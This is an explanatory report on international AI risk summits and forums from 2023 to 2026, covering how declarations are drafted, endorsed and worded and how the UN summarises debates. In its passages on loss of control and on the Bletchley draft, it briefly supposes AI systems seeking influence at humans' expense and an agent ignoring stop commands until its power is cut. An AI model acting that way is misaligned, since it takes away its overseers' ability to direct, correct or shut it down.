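# International conferences and regional forums on AI risk: how their joint statements are made, what they say and what they change

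## What are these meetings, and what do their statements commit anyone to?

International conferences on artificial intelligence (AI) risk are meetings where governments, scientists or both discuss what AI systems can do, what harm they may cause and how to prevent it. Most end with a published text. The British government held the first global AI risk summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park in Milton Keynes. Governments including those of the United States and China backed a joint declaration there. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. Older bodies also deal with AI, including the United Nations (UN), the parties to a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons, and regional groups such as Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies.

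*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) collects several reasons researchers give for favouring international agreements over purely national rules. The supply chain for AI chips is global, so checking that anyone keeps a promise probably requires international cooperation. Harm from AI crosses borders. And states that compete without any agreement may neglect safety in order to keep up. The paper also lists many existing initiatives, including the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (2019) and the G7's Hiroshima process (2023), and notes a common complaint that many of them rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. Lawyers use the term soft law for written norms like these, which guide behaviour but which no court can enforce.

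### The kinds of meeting and the texts they produce

The government hosting an AI summit invites other governments and asks them to endorse a declaration, which is a joint statement of aims that is not legally binding. A government endorses the declaration by letting its country be listed as a supporter. Newspapers often write that states "signed" a declaration, though there may be nothing to sign. The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), for example, ends with a plain list of names under the words "The countries represented were".

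The UN General Assembly, which has 193 member states, acts through resolutions. According to *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a UN guide for student simulations, these are recommendations, and only Security Council resolutions can be legally binding. The UN also runs a dialogue on AI governance that ends in a co-chairs' summary. The co-chairs issue this account of the debate on their own authority, without line-by-line agreement from the participating states.

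A treaty conference brings together the states that have joined a particular treaty. The most relevant treaty here is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980, whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties hold a review conference every five years and have argued for more than a decade about weapons that pick their own targets. A new protocol would bind the states that join it, but a decision to continue talks changes no state's legal duties.

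Regional groups differ greatly in power. APEC leaders adopted a text in Shenzhen in November 2026 within a framework that City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026) describes as voluntary, non-binding and consensus-based. The European Union can legislate, and its AI Act is law in every member state. The Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organisation, produced a framework convention on AI in 2024, a treaty that binds the states that ratify it.

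Scientists also hold their own meetings. When participants come from rival countries and speak for themselves rather than their governments, diplomats call the meeting an unofficial dialogue, or track two. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whose writing was led by Casper and Mindermann (2026), came out of one such meeting, which Singapore organised in May 2026. Its more than 100 contributors, including staff of an Indian ministry, OpenAI and Huawei, all took part in their individual capacities, and the text includes the statement that it is "not a policy document". The word "consensus" in its title means broad expert agreement on research priorities, not the diplomatic rule of the same name.

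Expert panels write longer assessments for governments to use. The best known is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members to its advisory panel, but the panel gave only technical feedback, and the chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has final responsibility for the report. According to its disclaimer, the contents do not necessarily represent the views of any supporting government.

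| Meeting or body | Text | Who speaks | Route to agreement | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI summit | Declaration | The governments on the list | Negotiation, then each government chooses whether to endorse | None |
| UN General Assembly | Resolution | The Assembly as a body | Consensus, or a majority vote if a member asks for one | Recommendation |
| UN dialogue on AI | Co-chairs' summary | The people presiding | None needed | None |
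| Weapons treaty conference | Final document; possibly a new protocol | The parties to the treaty | Consensus only | A protocol binds states that join it |
| APEC summit | Leaders' statement | 21 member economies | Consensus | None |
| European Union | Regulation | The EU's institutions | Legislative votes | Binding in member states |
| Scientists' dialogue | Consensus statement | Individuals | Participants settle a shared text | None |
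| Expert panel | Assessment | The writers and their chair | The writers decide after outside review | None |

### Consensus, votes and lists of names

A note by the secretariat of the UN's trade-law commission (UNCITRAL, 2007) describes how UN bodies take decisions in practice. In a committee of the General Assembly, each state has one vote, and a majority means more yes votes than no votes. States that abstain count as not voting.

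Under consensus, a body adopts a decision without a vote, and only if no participating state formally objects. This is less demanding than unanimity, because a state can dislike part of a text, put its reservation on the record and still let the text through. France did this when the trade-law commission approved a draft convention on bills of exchange. It did not oppose the consensus, but it put on record its view that the draft had shortcomings. The official record can also overstate how much states agreed. After the report of another session described a decision on arbitration as unanimous, African members insisted that there had been no consensus on one of its paragraphs, because they had reserved their position on it.

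The effect of an objection depends on whether the body can vote. Most UN bodies can, so a single objector can end the consensus but cannot block the proposal, which then goes to a vote. By 2007 the trade-law commission had held only one formal vote, in 1978, on whether to reopen a discussion about moving its offices to Vienna. When its members could not agree on parts of a draft, it put those passages in square brackets and left them to a later conference.

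Where consensus is the only method, one participant can "hold the others to ransom", a phrase that UNCITRAL relays. The weapons convention works this way. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report, states that any change requires the consent of all 128 parties; a change made outside the convention would avoid that requirement. In the autumn of 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations on autonomous weapons; a month later the convention's own conference closed without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. Campaigners blame the consensus rule and those who exploit it. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a deputy director of the organisation accuses some states of "weaponizing" consensus against progress.

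The case for consensus is that a recommendation works only if states choose to follow it. The United Nations guide argues that governments that lost a vote are less likely to carry out the result, and says that the Assembly adopts roughly 80% of its resolutions without a vote. The argument rests on incentives, and the guide does not compare how states behaved after votes and after consensus. The argument is stronger for texts that depend entirely on their supporters' willingness to act, since wide support is most of what gives them any effect. It is weaker when the aim is a legally binding prohibition, because waiting for the least willing state to agree can mean having no prohibition.

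How a text is adopted does not change its legal status. UN lawyers quoted by UNCITRAL say that a non-binding recommendation stays non-binding even if every state agrees to it, and that a binding decision is just as binding if it passed by a vote.

AI summits usually let each government choose whether to endorse a statement, so no government can veto it. A reluctant government stays off the list and the others go ahead, but the absent government has then made no commitment, not even a political one. A chair's own summary doesn't need any state to approve its wording, so it can record a demand that only a few states made or a dispute that nobody resolved. For the same reason, no state concedes anything by it.

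### An illustration with five states

The numbers in this example are invented. Five states, A to E, negotiate a text on AI. Suppose every possible text has a strength, from 1 (a call for more talks) to 10 (a ban with inspectors), and each state will accept any text up to its own limit. The limits are 2 for A, 4 for B, 6 for C, 7 for D and 9 for E.

Under consensus the text can be no stronger than 2, because A objects to anything above that. With endorsement by choice, the host can pick any strength and see who joins:

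- strength 2: five names
- strength 4: four names (B, C, D, E)
- strength 6: three names (C, D, E)
- strength 7: two names (D, E)
- strength 9: one name (E)

If mᵢ is the limit of state i, a consensus text can be no stronger than the smallest mᵢ, while a text of strength s is signed by the states with mᵢ ≥ s. If all five states vote, a majority can pass a text of strength up to 6, the limit of the middle state. Abstentions can raise that maximum. At strength 7, D and E vote yes, and if two of the other three states abstain, the text passes by two votes to one.

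Even under consensus, the ceiling rises from 2 to 4 if A announces that it is not taking part but lets the chair declare a consensus. UN lawyers accept this practice and treat a state that uses it as absent.

The model leaves out a good deal. Real negotiations cover several subjects at once, so A might accept a text of strength 4 on AI in return for help with something else, such as access to chips. Limits also change under pressure. At the weapons conference of November 2026, InfoCom reported, delegates argued over a few words through the night and finished after four in the morning. A tired delegation that doesn't want to be blamed for failure may accept a stronger or weaker text than it intended. States can have lower limits too. E might refuse to endorse a text of strength 2 because it thinks an empty text is worse than none. Finally, the count treats all endorsements as equal, although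 three that include the countries where the leading AI companies work are worth more than four that do not.

Vague wording is the most serious problem for the model, which assumes that a text has one strength, because states can judge the strength of the same words differently. The weapons conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. States that want a treaty and states that oppose one both accepted this wording, but the first group can read it as a step towards a treaty and the second as permission to stop short of one.

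### What the verbs concede

Much of the argument over wording concerns verbs, and the UN General Assembly has ruled on what one of them means. *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"* (2001), a draft decision put before the Assembly, describes both terms as neutral, constituting neither approval nor disapproval. The UN General Assembly's record of the decision (2001) shows that it was adopted on 7 September of that year. A government can therefore agree to "take note of" a report that it thinks is wrong.

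A state concedes more when it "recognises" a risk. It accepts that the risk is real, which its diplomats will find hard to deny at the next meeting, but it does not say that it will do anything. In their 2026 text, for example, the APEC leaders recognised a mutual interest in trade corridors staying open, according to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro* (2026), but no economy promised there to keep one open. On the regulation of AI, ABC Color found only praise for APEC's efforts to advance discussions, which approves of existing work without adding to it. The leaders went further on misuse, stating that economies should actively address risks such as the malicious use of AI, according to a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026).

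"Commit" and "resolve" are the strongest verbs that usually appear in a declaration, because they are promises about the speaker's own conduct. In a non-binding text these promises are only political, so a government that breaks one may lose some reputation or goodwill, but nobody can take it to court.

The strength of a commitment also depends on what follows the verb. At Bletchley, governments used a strong verb, "resolve", but the undertaking was modest: to sustain a global dialogue and continue research on safety. Almost any later meeting will count as keeping a promise to continue a dialogue. If governments instead committed to publish the results of specified safety tests by a fixed date, outsiders could check whether they had done so.

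### Agents, autonomy, loss of control and autonomous weapons

Several technical terms recur in these texts, and their meaning shifts between forums. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks, acting on other systems with little human supervision. Casper and Mindermann distinguish agents from earlier systems that generate text or images by their ability to act directly on their surroundings. For example, an agent with access to someone's email account can send a message that a chatbot would only draft, then read the reply and book a flight.

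Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts towards a goal without human direction. Discussions of general AI focus mainly on how much a system can do alone, so Bengio and colleagues define autonomous planning as the ability to develop and execute multi-step strategies with little or no human guidance. They also write about *human* autonomy, meaning people's ability to form and act on their own beliefs and goals. A statement about "risks to autonomy" may therefore concern people relying too heavily on AI rather than machines acting alone.

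Loss of control is a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio and colleagues define a "loss of control scenario" more narrowly, as one in which one or more systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Suppose an agent ignores commands to stop until engineers cut its power an hour later. Humans lost control for that hour under the broader definition, but not under the narrower one, because they had a clear way to regain it. In passive loss of control, which is slower, people hand over so many decisions to AI systems that human control wears away without any machine resisting it.

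An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person who activates it may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. A remotely operated drone does not meet the definition if its operator makes those choices. A weapon without AI can meet it if sensors and a fixed description of the target are enough to set off an attack. An agreement on autonomous weapons therefore does not carry over to autonomous AI agents, because a weapon can be fully autonomous in the sense used in Geneva without being able to plan, and an agent that plans for days may have nothing to do with weapons.

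### Main meetings, 2023 to 2026

- 1–2 November 2023: AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park
- March 2024: International Dialogue on AI Safety, Beijing
- May 2024: AI Seoul Summit
- September 2024: International Dialogue on AI Safety, Venice
- February 2025: AI Action Summit, Paris
- April 2025: International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, Singapore
- July 2025: International Dialogue on AI Safety, Shanghai
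- February 2026: AI Impact Summit, New Delhi
- 18–19 May 2026: second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, Singapore
- July 2026: UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva
- 16–21 November 2026: Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, Geneva
- 18–19 November 2026: APEC Economic Leaders' Meeting, Shenzhen

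## How is a declaration drafted and signed at an AI summit?

Months before the summit, the host government decides what it will be about and whom to invite. Its officials draft the declaration and send it to the invited governments, which propose changes. The host revises the text, and each government then decides whether to endorse it. Most of this happens in private, but Bloomberg obtained a draft of the Bletchley declaration about two weeks before that summit, so outsiders can follow part of its drafting.

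### The host and the guest list

In 2018 a House of Lords committee suggested that Britain hold a global AI summit in London by the end of 2019, but none followed at the time. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), the idea came back in May 2023, when the chief executives of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. Sunak announced one the next month, so frontier AI companies helped start the series.

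On 10 August the government named Jonathan Black and Matthew Clifford as Sunak's special representatives for the summit. The summit was then less than three months away, and Akin Gump's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, lists what was still undecided: the exact date, the guest list, who in the government was in charge, what the meeting should produce and whether China could attend.

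Outside advisers helped to fill some of these gaps. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, reports that its staff worked with the British government behind the scenes. It says they argued for an international panel of experts and a commitment to test advanced models before release, and advised on a possible AI institute. The declaration mentions safety testing but sets up neither a panel nor an institute, so this advice probably affected the announcements around the declaration more than the declaration itself.

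The invitation to China caused the most argument. Liz Truss, a former prime minister from Sunak's own party, wrote to ask him to reconsider and stressed the need to work with allies, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). Ritchie and colleagues write that Sunak's team thought an agreement would mean far less without China's support, although nobody was sure that Beijing would accept the invitation. Beijing sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. He also attended the government leaders' closed meetings on the second day, though the organisers did not publicly acknowledge his attendance at the time, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary on the University of Southampton's website.

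A host has some control over who signs a declaration because it chooses whom to invite. The Bletchley summit was small, and all 28 countries present endorsed the text, as did the European Union. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak emphasises that every nation represented had signed. Later hosts invited more widely. The Paris and New Delhi summits each drew people from more than 100 countries, and at both, some of the countries present did not sign.

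### From the draft to the final text

The draft that Bloomberg obtained is dated 16 October 2023. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, report that officials wanted to settle the wording by 25 October, which left the guests nine days. A person familiar with the matter told them that the British government was already close to a final version, so there had probably been earlier rounds.

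Some of the phrases that Milligan and Deutsch quote can be set beside the declaration that the UK government published on 1 November.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| How developers and users should treat AI | "must be designed, developed, deployed, and used" safely | "should be designed, developed, deployed, and used" safely |
| Possible harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
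| Source of that harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Misuse and control | "The most significant of these risks arise from" them | "Substantial risks may arise from" them |
| What a control problem is | AI "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Developers with special responsibility | those with "potentially dangerous" capabilities | those with "potentially harmful" systems |

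Britain kept the word "catastrophic", which it had pushed other countries to accept. "Dangerous" occurs four times in the draft passages that Milligan and Deutsch quote, but nowhere in the final text. "Must" became "should", which turns a requirement into advice. The draft also ranked misuse and control problems as the most significant risks at the frontier, while the final text says only that substantial risks may come from them.

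The passage on control changed most. The draft described AI systems that might try to gain influence at the expense of humans. A government that doubts AI will ever do this could hardly sign such a statement. The final wording refers to "issues of control", which is broad enough to cover both a system that merely misunderstands what its users want and one that seeks power, so governments that disagree about the second risk could all accept it.

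The two texts don't show who asked for these changes. Milligan and Deutsch report the wishes of only one guest, the European Commission. It wanted a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety and an approach that matched the EU's own AI legislation, including its attention to cyber-attacks and to advanced systems escaping control. The Commission therefore had little reason to want a softer passage on control, so the pressure probably came from elsewhere.

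Other wording in the final text looks like the result of bargaining. "Where appropriate" or "as appropriate" occurs five times. Four sentences refer to "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", which lets a government support cooperation without supporting a new institution. Two passages allow for "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so that countries with very different laws can all claim to comply. Bloomberg published only extracts of the British draft, so some of this wording may have been there from the start.

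Officials had also discussed holding follow-up meetings every six months. In the final text, the governments say only that they look forward to meeting again in 2024. They did meet six months later, in Seoul.

The declaration was already public when the leaders held their closed session on 2 November. They could discuss what to do next, but officials had settled the wording.

### Who joined and who stayed off the list

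| Summit | Host | Main theme | Text and endorsers | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | United Kingdom | Risks of frontier AI | Bletchley Declaration: 28 countries and the EU | None among those present |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Seoul Declaration: 10 countries and the EU. Ministerial Statement: 27 countries and the EU | China |
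| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Innovation, public benefit, work and the environment | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI: 58 countries, plus organisations | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | Access to AI and its use for development | New Delhi Declaration: 86 countries and two organisations at first, 91 in all later | None of the United States, China, the EU or the United Kingdom |

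A list can grow after the summit ends. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year late.

The Seoul summit produced two lists of signatories because it had two sessions. According to the UK government's programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak co-chaired a leaders' session on 21 May, and ministers met the next day. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records that ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, while 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement. The ten countries were the G7 members, Australia, Singapore and South Korea.

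China is on neither list. The Independent reported that it took part in the summit talks but did not sign the ministers' statement. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that China attended the ministers' meetings that same day. Ritchie and colleagues note that China did not rule out joining in future, but they give no reason for its decision not to sign.

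China may have objected to the ministers' agreement to work on thresholds for "severe risk" from AI models, which was more specific than anything at Bletchley. Or it may have objected to the format, in which the G7 and three other countries had agreed a declaration the day before. These accounts don't show which explanation, if either, is correct.

A country's absence from a statement doesn't always indicate disagreement. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) opens with a list of the countries whose ministers supported it. This list omits Brazil, China and Ireland, which were on the Bletchley list, and adds Mexico and New Zealand. Ireland's absence is very weak evidence that it disagreed, because it belongs to the EU, whose representative endorsed the statement.

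In Paris, 58 countries, including China, France and India, signed the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. Organisations outside government also signed, such as the AI company Hugging Face and a European consumer group. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, which was more surprising because the United Kingdom had founded the summit series.

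They gave very different reasons. The British government said in a brief statement that the text did not go far enough on the global governance of AI or on its effects on national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his speech to the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He also told other leaders not to cooperate with "authoritarian regimes" on AI, which many listeners took to mean China. If both governments meant what they said, no single change to the text could have satisfied both, since the stronger provisions on governance that Britain wanted would have annoyed the United States.

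Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye are also on the Bletchley list but not the Paris one. The Paris list doesn't show whether they objected, stayed away or didn't answer in time. The US and British absences can be treated as positions on the text only because Vance and the British government explained them.

### New Delhi: more names and weaker verbs

India co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the next one, from 16 to 21 February 2026. Seven working groups prepared the meeting, each on a theme such as science, skills or access to computing, and the declaration has a section for each theme. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reproduces the full text.

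In most of the sections, the governments agree that a subject matters, then note or recognise a voluntary scheme connected with it. In the section on access to AI, for example, they recognise the importance of making AI resources affordable, then "take note" of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which they describe as voluntary and non-binding. No government promises to fund anything or share chips.

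One theme also changed its name, from "safe and trusted AI" in the working group to "Secure and Trusted AI" in the matching section of the declaration. The words "safe", "safety" and "risk" do not appear anywhere in the declaration. Nor does it mention misinformation, surveillance or new pathogens, although an AFP report in Free Malaysia Today describes it as cautious about dangers including these. It does include a general remark that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important.

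The text dates the participants' gathering to 19 February. Observers expected its release on Friday 20 February, but it came out late on Saturday. The Indian government said it had waited a day to collect as many signatories as possible. AFP counted 86 countries. Bhavsar gives 88 countries and international organisations, which leaves two organisations beyond AFP's 86 countries, though her headline calls all 88 countries. The count later rose to 91 countries and organisations, according to Vikaspedia, an Indian government portal.

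The most striking addition was the United States. On the Friday, Michael Kratsios, the head of its delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The same day, the United States and India signed a separate declaration supporting an approach to AI that is friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation. A day later, the United States was also on the main list, alongside China.

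The wording may explain how Kratsios's government could do both. The declaration doesn't contain the words "governance" or "regulation". It contains "voluntary" ten times, including three times in the phrase "voluntary and non-binding". The governments say they will work towards a shared understanding of how AI could serve humanity, but "while respecting national sovereignty". In the section on security, they praise "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation, which is close to what the American delegation had been arguing for all week.

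The verbs follow the same pattern. The governments wrote "we resolve" four times in the Bletchley declaration but never in the New Delhi one, where they wrote "take note" six times. Diplomats are likely to read "take note" as neutral, as the UN General Assembly does, even though an AI summit isn't a UN body.

This explanation rests only on the declaration's text. The final wording doesn't show whether Indian officials included these phrases from the start or added them to win over a particular delegation, and neither AFP nor *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an American official on why the United States joined. The United States also had other reasons to please its host. India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains, on the sidelines of the summit, and it would have been awkward for the United States to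 refuse to sign India's declaration in the same week.

Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi text is harder to reconcile with its earlier refusal to sign the Paris statement, which it said did too little on global governance and national security. The New Delhi text has no provisions on global governance and only one sentence on security. Either Britain's standards changed in the intervening year or its published reasons for refusing in Paris were incomplete.

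Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, told AFP that the declaration was "another round of generic voluntary promises". She also counted the long list of endorsers against it. She argued that the United States' endorsement, after its refusal in Paris, showed that the AI industry approved of the agenda. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, told AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that the most important thing was that governments had made any at all. He said countries should now build on them to reach legally binding commitments that protect their people from unacceptable risks.

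Kak is right that the list of signatories and the wording are linked. Governments that agree on very little will still sign a text that requires little of them. Her claim about industry goes beyond the evidence. China, the EU and dozens of developing countries also endorsed the text, and many of them could have had their own reasons to prefer voluntary schemes and a reference to sovereignty, such as wanting to control their future AI laws.

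Russell values the declaration as a first step, so his defence depends on what follows it. The record up to New Delhi gives him little support. In a little over two years, summit participants went from resolving to cooperate on frontier AI risks to taking note of voluntary platforms, so governments had been moving away from binding commitments. The declaration also contains little that could be called a government commitment. The nearest thing is a closing sentence in which the participants "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations". The strongest argument on his side may be that the United States and China are both on the list. They stayed in the process, and any later binding agreement would need them.

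### How much the theme matters

A summit's theme affects which subjects reach the draft. Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit and focused on frontier AI, and its declaration has a long paragraph on catastrophic harm. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and stressed innovation, jobs and the environment. Its statement covers access, labour markets, sustainability and the danger of a few companies dominating the market. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" to deal with AI risks. India's AI Impact Summit focused on development, and its declaration is mostly about who gets to use AI.

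People at a summit can discuss subjects outside its theme without those subjects reaching the text. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Nolan that people at New Delhi discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it made the official outcome. A broad theme can also keep subjects out of the text, because each one gets less room. According to AFP, analysts predicted before the summit that its wide focus would make strong pledges unlikely.

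The effect of the summit's theme is hard to separate from that of other changes. Both the American and British governments changed between Seoul and Paris. President Biden, who had issued an executive order on AI safety to coincide with Bletchley, had left office by the time the United States refused to sign the Paris statement. The United States might also have refused to sign at a safety-themed summit in February 2025.

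Paris and New Delhi make a better comparison, because the same American administration refused to sign the Paris declaration but signed the New Delhi one. This suggests that theme and wording matter, but it doesn't show which mattered more or how much the host's relations with Washington affected the decision.

The host's other aims also matter. India wanted business as well as a long list of signatories. Its electronics minister said he expected more than $200 billion of investment over the next two years, and some policymakers told Nolan that the summit continued a shift from governance to commerce that had begun in Paris. A host that values the number of signatories above all has good reason to cut any phrase that might keep one from signing.

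### Geneva in 2027

Swiss president Guy Parmelin announced around the time of the New Delhi meeting that Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. The United Arab Emirates is due to follow in 2028. Early listings call the Geneva event the "AI Summit", without a theme word like "Safety", "Action" or "Impact".

Switzerland endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, the ministers' statement in Seoul and the Paris statement as a guest. Its first public decisions as host will probably be the theme and the guest list. If it follows Britain's approach, other governments will still be changing the wording in the last weeks before the summit. If it follows India's, thematic groups will settle the outline well before then, so a government that wants a section on loss of control will have to ask for one early.

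## How does the United Nations sum up a debate among all its members?

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Every member state may attend the Dialogue, whereas the Swiss government will choose whom to invite to the AI summit in the same city in 2027. Delegations from 163 countries came to the July meeting, which ended with a summary by the two ambassadors who chaired it instead of a negotiated declaration.

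### Why there was no declaration

UN members promised the Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that they adopted in September 2024. Talks on how the Dialogue should work started in January 2025. In June the United Nations (2025) published a draft under which two diplomats would lead consultations on a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, to be adopted before a review of the Compact. By 17 July the text no longer included this plan, according to *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a notice from CADE, a civil society project that follows digital policy.

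The final version, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), replaces the earlier plan with a weaker provision. The chairs of the second Dialogue are to consult governments and "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The Assembly adopted the final version without a vote on 26 August 2025. The drafts don't show which governments objected to the earlier plan.

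Under both the June draft and the final resolution, the chairs of the first Dialogue were to identify the main topics and draft a summary, not negotiate a text. The meeting can last no more than two days, and companies, academics and campaigners take part alongside governments. Governments could have settled a declaration in advance, as they did before Bletchley, but up to 193 states would have had to negotiate it line by line, on questions they had just agreed to postpone.

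The resolution also limits the Dialogue to non-military AI. The Dialogue's stated purpose is to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to close digital divides between and within countries. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI is one of seven topics under that purpose, which also include capacity gaps, human rights and open-source software.

### From 1,500 submissions to 18 pages

The co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia to the UN. From January 2026 they held consultations online and in several regions, and organisations and individuals sent them more than 1,500 written submissions, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). The co-chairs grouped the seven topics into four themes and asked for volunteers to help lead the discussions. Almost 200 people and organisations submitted 366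 expressions of interest, according to the co-chairs' letter on the United Nations (2026) website.

In Geneva, ministers and other heads of delegation gave statements in plenary, and panels discussed the four themes in separate sessions. The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists two of these sessions, on AI's opportunities and on the AI divide, at the same time on the first afternoon, so a one-person delegation could attend only one of them. According to a United Nations programme note, one purpose of the thematic discussions was to find possible priority actions "for consideration in the Co-Chairs' summary". The co-chairs, López and Tammsaar, decided which actions to include.

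The 18-page summary came out on 8 September, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. That was nine weeks after the meeting closed, whereas the British government published the Bletchley Declaration on the first day of its summit.

China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported on 8 July that the Dialogue "has called for" an inclusive global AI governance system (*Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, 2026). But the Dialogue has no procedure for calling for anything. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had asked for a global governance mechanism in his opening speech, and many delegates may have agreed with him, but readers could not compare Xinhua's version with the co-chairs' until two months later.

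### Four areas of "emerging convergence"

López and Tammsaar wrote that they had seen views begin to converge in four areas. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the passage. Each area roughly matches one of the themes.

| Theme of the session | Area of emerging convergence |
|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | AI holds promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity, "not access alone" |
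| Bridging AI divides | Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so sustained investment and cooperation are essential |
| Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights | Human rights, and in particular the protection of children, must be considered throughout the life of an AI system |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and interoperability | No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, so countries need compatible approaches, and the UN is a good place to work on them |

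The claim about human rights looks doubtful as a description of the debate. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, compares delegations' statements in Geneva and concludes that human rights divide states. The Group of 77 and China, the main coalition of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. The EU, Australia and Uruguay asked for AI grounded in human rights law.

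A government's silence on human rights doesn't mean it opposes them. All these governments had let the 2025 resolution pass, and it lists human rights among the Dialogue's topics. But that agreement was already a year old when the meeting took place, so "emerging" is an odd word for it. The co-chairs' phrase about "respecting, protecting and promoting" rights also closely follows the session's title, so this part of the summary may be based more on the mandate than on what delegates said.

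The co-chairs have better support for what they say about access and capacity, which EJIL: Talk! also identifies as the one theme that recurred across the statements. Child protection came up repeatedly too. Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge at the opening, according to Brookings, an American think tank.

### What became of the safety session

The session on safe and trustworthy AI took place on the morning of 7 July. Its opening speeches and first panel were much more specific than the four areas. Both can be read in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript with no official standing.

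Costa Rica's representative, who co-led the session, proposed what she called "minimal viable interoperability", in which countries would keep their own AI laws but be able to use each other's evidence. She wanted them to work before the 2027 Dialogue on shared terminology, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reporting, and ways of testing AI in many languages. She also said that AI agents acting for people or institutions need verifiable identities, a traceable record of who authorised them, and an effective way to withdraw that authority.

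Her co-lead, Rebecca Finlay of the non-profit Partnership on AI, reminded attendees that Guterres had called the previous day for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. She wanted governments to take precautionary action on the most severe risks, on the advice of independent experts.

Two panellists disagreed about how hard interoperability would be. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, said that officials had compared the G7's Hiroshima framework with a Southeast Asian one and found far more similarities than gaps. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, said that his company had tried to use AI to match up the requirements of different rules and found that the same word could mean different work. In an international technical standard, he said, "transparency" means that a company can explain its model, while under the EU's AI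 Act it means keeping logs and other evidence. Both accounts could be right if frameworks agree on principles but require different detailed checks. In that case, Costa Rica's shared terminology would be only a small part of the work needed.

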